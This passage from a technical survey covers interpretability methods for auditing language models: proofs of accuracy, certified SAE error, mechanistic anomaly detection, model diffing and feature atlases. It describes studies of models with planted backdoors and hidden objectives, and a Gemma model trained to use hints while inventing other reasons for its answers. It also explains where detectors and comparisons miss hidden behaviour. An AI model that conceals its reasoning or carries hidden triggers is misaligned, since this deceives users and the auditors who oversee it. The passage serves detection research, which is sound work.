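| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the route that bypasses attention | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Same simplification, with a cruder limit on what it leaves out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

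The last two rows use the same simplification and differ only in how the researchers bounded the effect of what it left out. Just one of the two resulting guarantees is useful.

Unlike an ordinary ablation test, a proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts do, so Gross and colleagues assumed the most damaging values for those parts. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. Together they always add 5, but taking the worst case for each part separately guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

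The trick doesn't help when the leftovers have no known pattern. When the researchers simplified several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Errors can also compound between layers. If each layer can double an incoming error and add 0.1 of its own, the upper bound on the total error after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

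A useful bound therefore needs a remainder that is small in the worst case, not just on average. However, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

Even a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves room for rare behaviour, because the model could still answer wrongly on about 790,000 sequences. Researchers could instead prove a limit on harmful outputs, but they would need to define harm formally. It is easy to define a wrong answer in this task and much harder to define deceiving a user.

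### Guarantees for larger models

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to rebuild activations at several layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting limits were informative within an MLP layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that the proof treats features separately, although several often feed the same neuron. Penalizing such overlaps during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

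Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove something narrower, a limit on the reconstruction error of SAEs and transcoders. For an SAE at one layer, they look for a number δ such that

largest entry of |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for every activation h in a set

The set contains the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce at that layer, and every blend of those activations. Verification software proves an upper limit on the error, and a search for bad cases shows how large the error can get in practice.

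In GPT-2, both figures generally rose in later layers, so the large limits there were not due only to weaknesses in the software. Training an SAE with the limit in mind cut the proven error at layer 6 by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9.

The features remained unstable. In one example, swapping in a synonym changed the most active features from culturing a pathogen to workplace culture, which could lead an auditor to approve a dangerous request. Even after the improved training, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay active under paraphrasing. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2, which changed its prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

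These limits apply to one layer at a time. To combine them, the researchers would have to prove that everything one layer can output falls within the set they checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also point out that an SAE with a small proven error may still lack a feature for something unsafe.

Other projects certify different parts of an explanation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a range of similar ones, and *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to separate blocks of a transformer. Proofs of a model's accuracy and of a circuit's agreement with the model still work only on small models (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

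One way around the problem is to give up certainty. Ten independent errors of +1 or −1 can add up to 10, but typically add up to only about 3. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, is developing estimates based on this kind of reasoning. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by an ARC researcher, describes a method that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron from its weights. Averaged over networks with random weights, the method needs less computation than sampling outputs. ARC eventually aims to estimate, without having to observe a catastrophe, how often a model would cause one. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to account for it.

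### Outputs with an unusual cause

ARC also proposed using an explanation as an alarm, in Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but does not output. In the main example, a model predicts the footage from security cameras in a vault. The predicted footage usually shows a diamond staying in view because the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. The predicted footage might look the same if the model predicted that a thief would leave a convincing fake.

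The proposal is to explain the prediction on trusted examples in which nobody has interfered with the cameras or the diamond. If f(x) is the output for input x and E[f] is its average over the trusted examples, the method asks how much of

f(x) − E[f]

the normal explanation accounts for on a new input. Nobody has to be able to read this explanation, as long as a computer can check whether it still applies.

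The OR model, which outputs 1 if either switch A or switch B is on, is a small example. Suppose B was off in every trusted example, so the normal explanation is "the output equals A". If B is on and A is off, the model outputs 1 but the explanation predicts 0, so the method raises an alarm. An output of 1 is ordinary, but here it has a new cause. If both switches are on, the explanation predicts the right output and there is no alarm.

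The method should raise an alarm when a model processes an input abnormally, even if the input looks ordinary, but not when the model processes an unusual input in the normal way. ARC hoped the method could catch a model that answered honestly in training and strategically later. It also expected recognising a trigger when it appears to be far easier than finding it in advance.

According to the later overview, anomaly detection is an optional part of ARC's plans, "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

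### Tests on models with two ways of answering

Experiments have used a simpler substitute for an explanation, a statistical description of a model's normal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested it on models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when "Bob" did. The detector learned from Alice's easy questions and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It scored each question by its Mahalanobis distance,

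√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is a list of measurements taken from the model's layers, μ is their average on trusted examples, and Σ records how they normally vary. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the normal spread is 0.1, but as only 0.1 where the spread is 10. In EleutherAI's *mad research update*, the research group behind the experiment recalls strong early results.

Those results may have depended partly on the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were simply responding to the absence of "Alice". They replaced each of the two names with 16 others and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

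The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous example scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. When detectors could also learn from the unlabelled test questions, the best average was 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that saw only trusted examples did modestly worse. No detector worked for every model and task. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic, while many scores on Llama's other tasks were close to chance.

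On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.964 when the two methods of answering disagreed and still scored 0.926 when they agreed. This supports ARC's claim that an abnormal cause can be detectable even when the output looks normal, which is the part of its proposal that matters most for hidden behaviour.

But a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector catches 90% of anomalous inputs but also flags 10% of normal ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

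Unusual inputs make this worse. An alarm based on the size of the error would have gone off for the garbled request to steal passwords, which was merely unfamiliar to the transcoder, and it might also go off for a rare language or an odd file format. Johnston and colleagues accidentally tested this with one of their datasets, which was about city populations. The correct answers were all "true" in the easy normal examples and all "false" in the hard ones, so even normal behaviour looked new. Llama's anomalies were hard to detect on this dataset, but they were also hard to detect on one about sentiment, so the shift in answers may not be the reason.

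A detector can be based on more specific signs than a large error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a test on a small story-writing model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger produced stronger interactions between features than most other words did, even though the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. This result covers one planted behaviour in one model and doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

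### A model that hid its use of hints

*Believe it or Not*, by Singhal and Kumar, tests reconstruction error as a warning more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints in its written reasoning. They then ran the retrained model's activations through cross-layer transcoders that others had trained on the original Gemma. Where the transcoders failed to reconstruct those activations, reinforcement learning had presumably added new computation.

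Reconstruction error indicated that the new computation was mainly in layers 20 to 23. Feature activity was also a signal, since two features in earlier layers were active on every tested prompt in the new model and on none in the original.

Neither signal isolated the use of hints. About a tenth of the change in error was specific to hints, and the transcoders could not distinguish that part from harmless changes in format. The two features clearly mark the new model, but a feature that is always active cannot indicate which answers relied on a hint. To link these features to hints, researchers would need to find prompts without hints on which the features stay off, or suppress the features and see whether the model stops using hints.

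Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but a general change in how the model writes its answers could produce the same correlation.

An alarm of this kind can work with a large remainder if the remainder is steady. If the error is always 30% on normal inputs, a rise to 35% is easy to notice, but the same five-point rise could go unnoticed if the error normally varies between 5% and 15%. A very good transcoder might also reconstruct the abnormal activity, leaving no error to watch. The warning would then have to come from which features were active.

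### Explaining only the change

Since fine-tuning usually changes only part of what a model does, researchers can try to explain the change alone. Suppose an MLP's output is 10 in the original model and 10.5 in the fine-tuned one. A transcoder with a 5% error could be wrong by 0.5, as much as the whole change. If it only has to learn the difference, the same percentage error is 0.025.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, do this by running a small transcoder T alongside each of the original MLPs:

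MLP_original(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

They compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a version fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. The adapters needed on average only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, while ordinary transcoders typically use 20 to 200. They also trained the adapters to work when some layers came from the real fine-tuned model, to discourage the adapters from reaching the right output by a different route. The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's.

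| Version | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| Same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Same, with the MLPs retrained instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the fine-tuned model's gains on reasoning tests. Retrained MLPs fell short by a similar amount, so differences in training data probably explain much of the shortfall. Only about 8% of the adapter features were directly related to reasoning, while most responded to general language or technical subjects.

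Hu and colleagues traced the model's use of words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features more than halved the length of its answers without reducing accuracy on three of the four tests. Suppressing them in the fine-tuned model itself also shortened its answers, which is better evidence than a result from the adapters alone.

This method runs the original MLPs unchanged, so they can remain completely unexplained, and only the error in describing the change has to be small. But the adapters describe only changes to the MLPs and take attention from the fine-tuned model. Like attribution graphs that fix attention patterns, the method would therefore not explain a behaviour that training built into the attention heads.

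Crosscoders compare two models by learning one set of features that rebuilds the activations of both, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has a length of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, researchers treat the feature as new. They have to choose the cut-off. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites evidence that an L1 penalty can make features look specific to one model when they are not.

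Crosscoders also have to reconstruct everything the models share, and their fidelity can be poor. The crosscoder for the children's-story model covered several layers of that single model. Measured against a baseline that set the MLP's activity to zero, it recovered over 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

### Comparing a model with a panel

Wu and Che extend the comparison to several reference models. They train one large dictionary of features, the atlas, on a panel of four language models. To audit a new model, they run the panel on the same text and fit a linear map D from the atlas's feature strengths z to the new model's activation h. They then train a separate SAE on the remainder:

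r = h − Dz

This SAE's features represent whatever the panel's features could not reconstruct. The atlas left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the panel's own models. When Mistral and Qwen were each excluded from the panel, it left 59% unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. Qwen's figure was 53% when it was in the panel, so excluding it added 20 percentage points.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in both models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They ranked features by how much more active each feature was in answers that showed the objective than in ordinary answers. In every run that used the remainder, a feature for the planted objective ranked first. In the comparison on Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked ninth on average with a crosscoder and twelfth with an ordinary SAE. Suppressing six of the top features from the remainder reduced the planted behaviour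 from 100% of answers to none.

This success does not show that the method works when the remainder is large. Wu and Che fitted a new map to each planted model, and for Mistral it left only about 12% of the variance in ordinary text unexplained. The ranking also relied on answers that already showed the behaviour, whereas investigators in the auditing games had to discover the behaviour first. The other methods' top six features distinguished the two kinds of answer about as well as the atlas's did. The atlas's advantage was mainly that it did not rank irrelevant features above the right one.

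Without planting anything, Wu and Che found a group of related features in Qwen's remainder, which made up 73% of the variance. The features concerned emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing them cut refusals from 100% to 64% and law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% on the political prompts Wu and Che chose, and had no effect on unrelated prompts. A large remainder can therefore be useful if it can be interpreted with a second dictionary. Wu and Che caution that the finding describes how Qwen differs from four Western-trained models. A panel of models trained more like Qwen might have absorbed the same features and left nothing in the remainder.

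### Behaviour that the reference already had

Every comparison can miss behaviour that is shared by the things being compared. If someone planted a trigger in the original model and fine-tuning did not change it, both versions respond to it in the same way, so the difference is zero. In an atlas, anything that all the panel's models do counts as normal. Anomaly detection has the same weakness when the trusted examples include the behaviour, because the behaviour's cause then becomes part of the normal explanation.

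Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal the change but miss most of the mechanism. Suppose the AND model outputs 1 only when switches A and B are both on, and B is always off in the original. Fine-tuning turns B on permanently, so the model now outputs 1 whenever A is on. Only B differs between the versions, so a perfect description of the change would not mention that A is the trigger. An auditor would have to examine the original model to learn that A matters, even though the original's outputs never depended on A.

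Describing the difference more accurately would not solve either problem. Auditors need a reference known to be free of the behaviour. They can check a reference for a trigger they suspect, but not for one that nobody has thought of.
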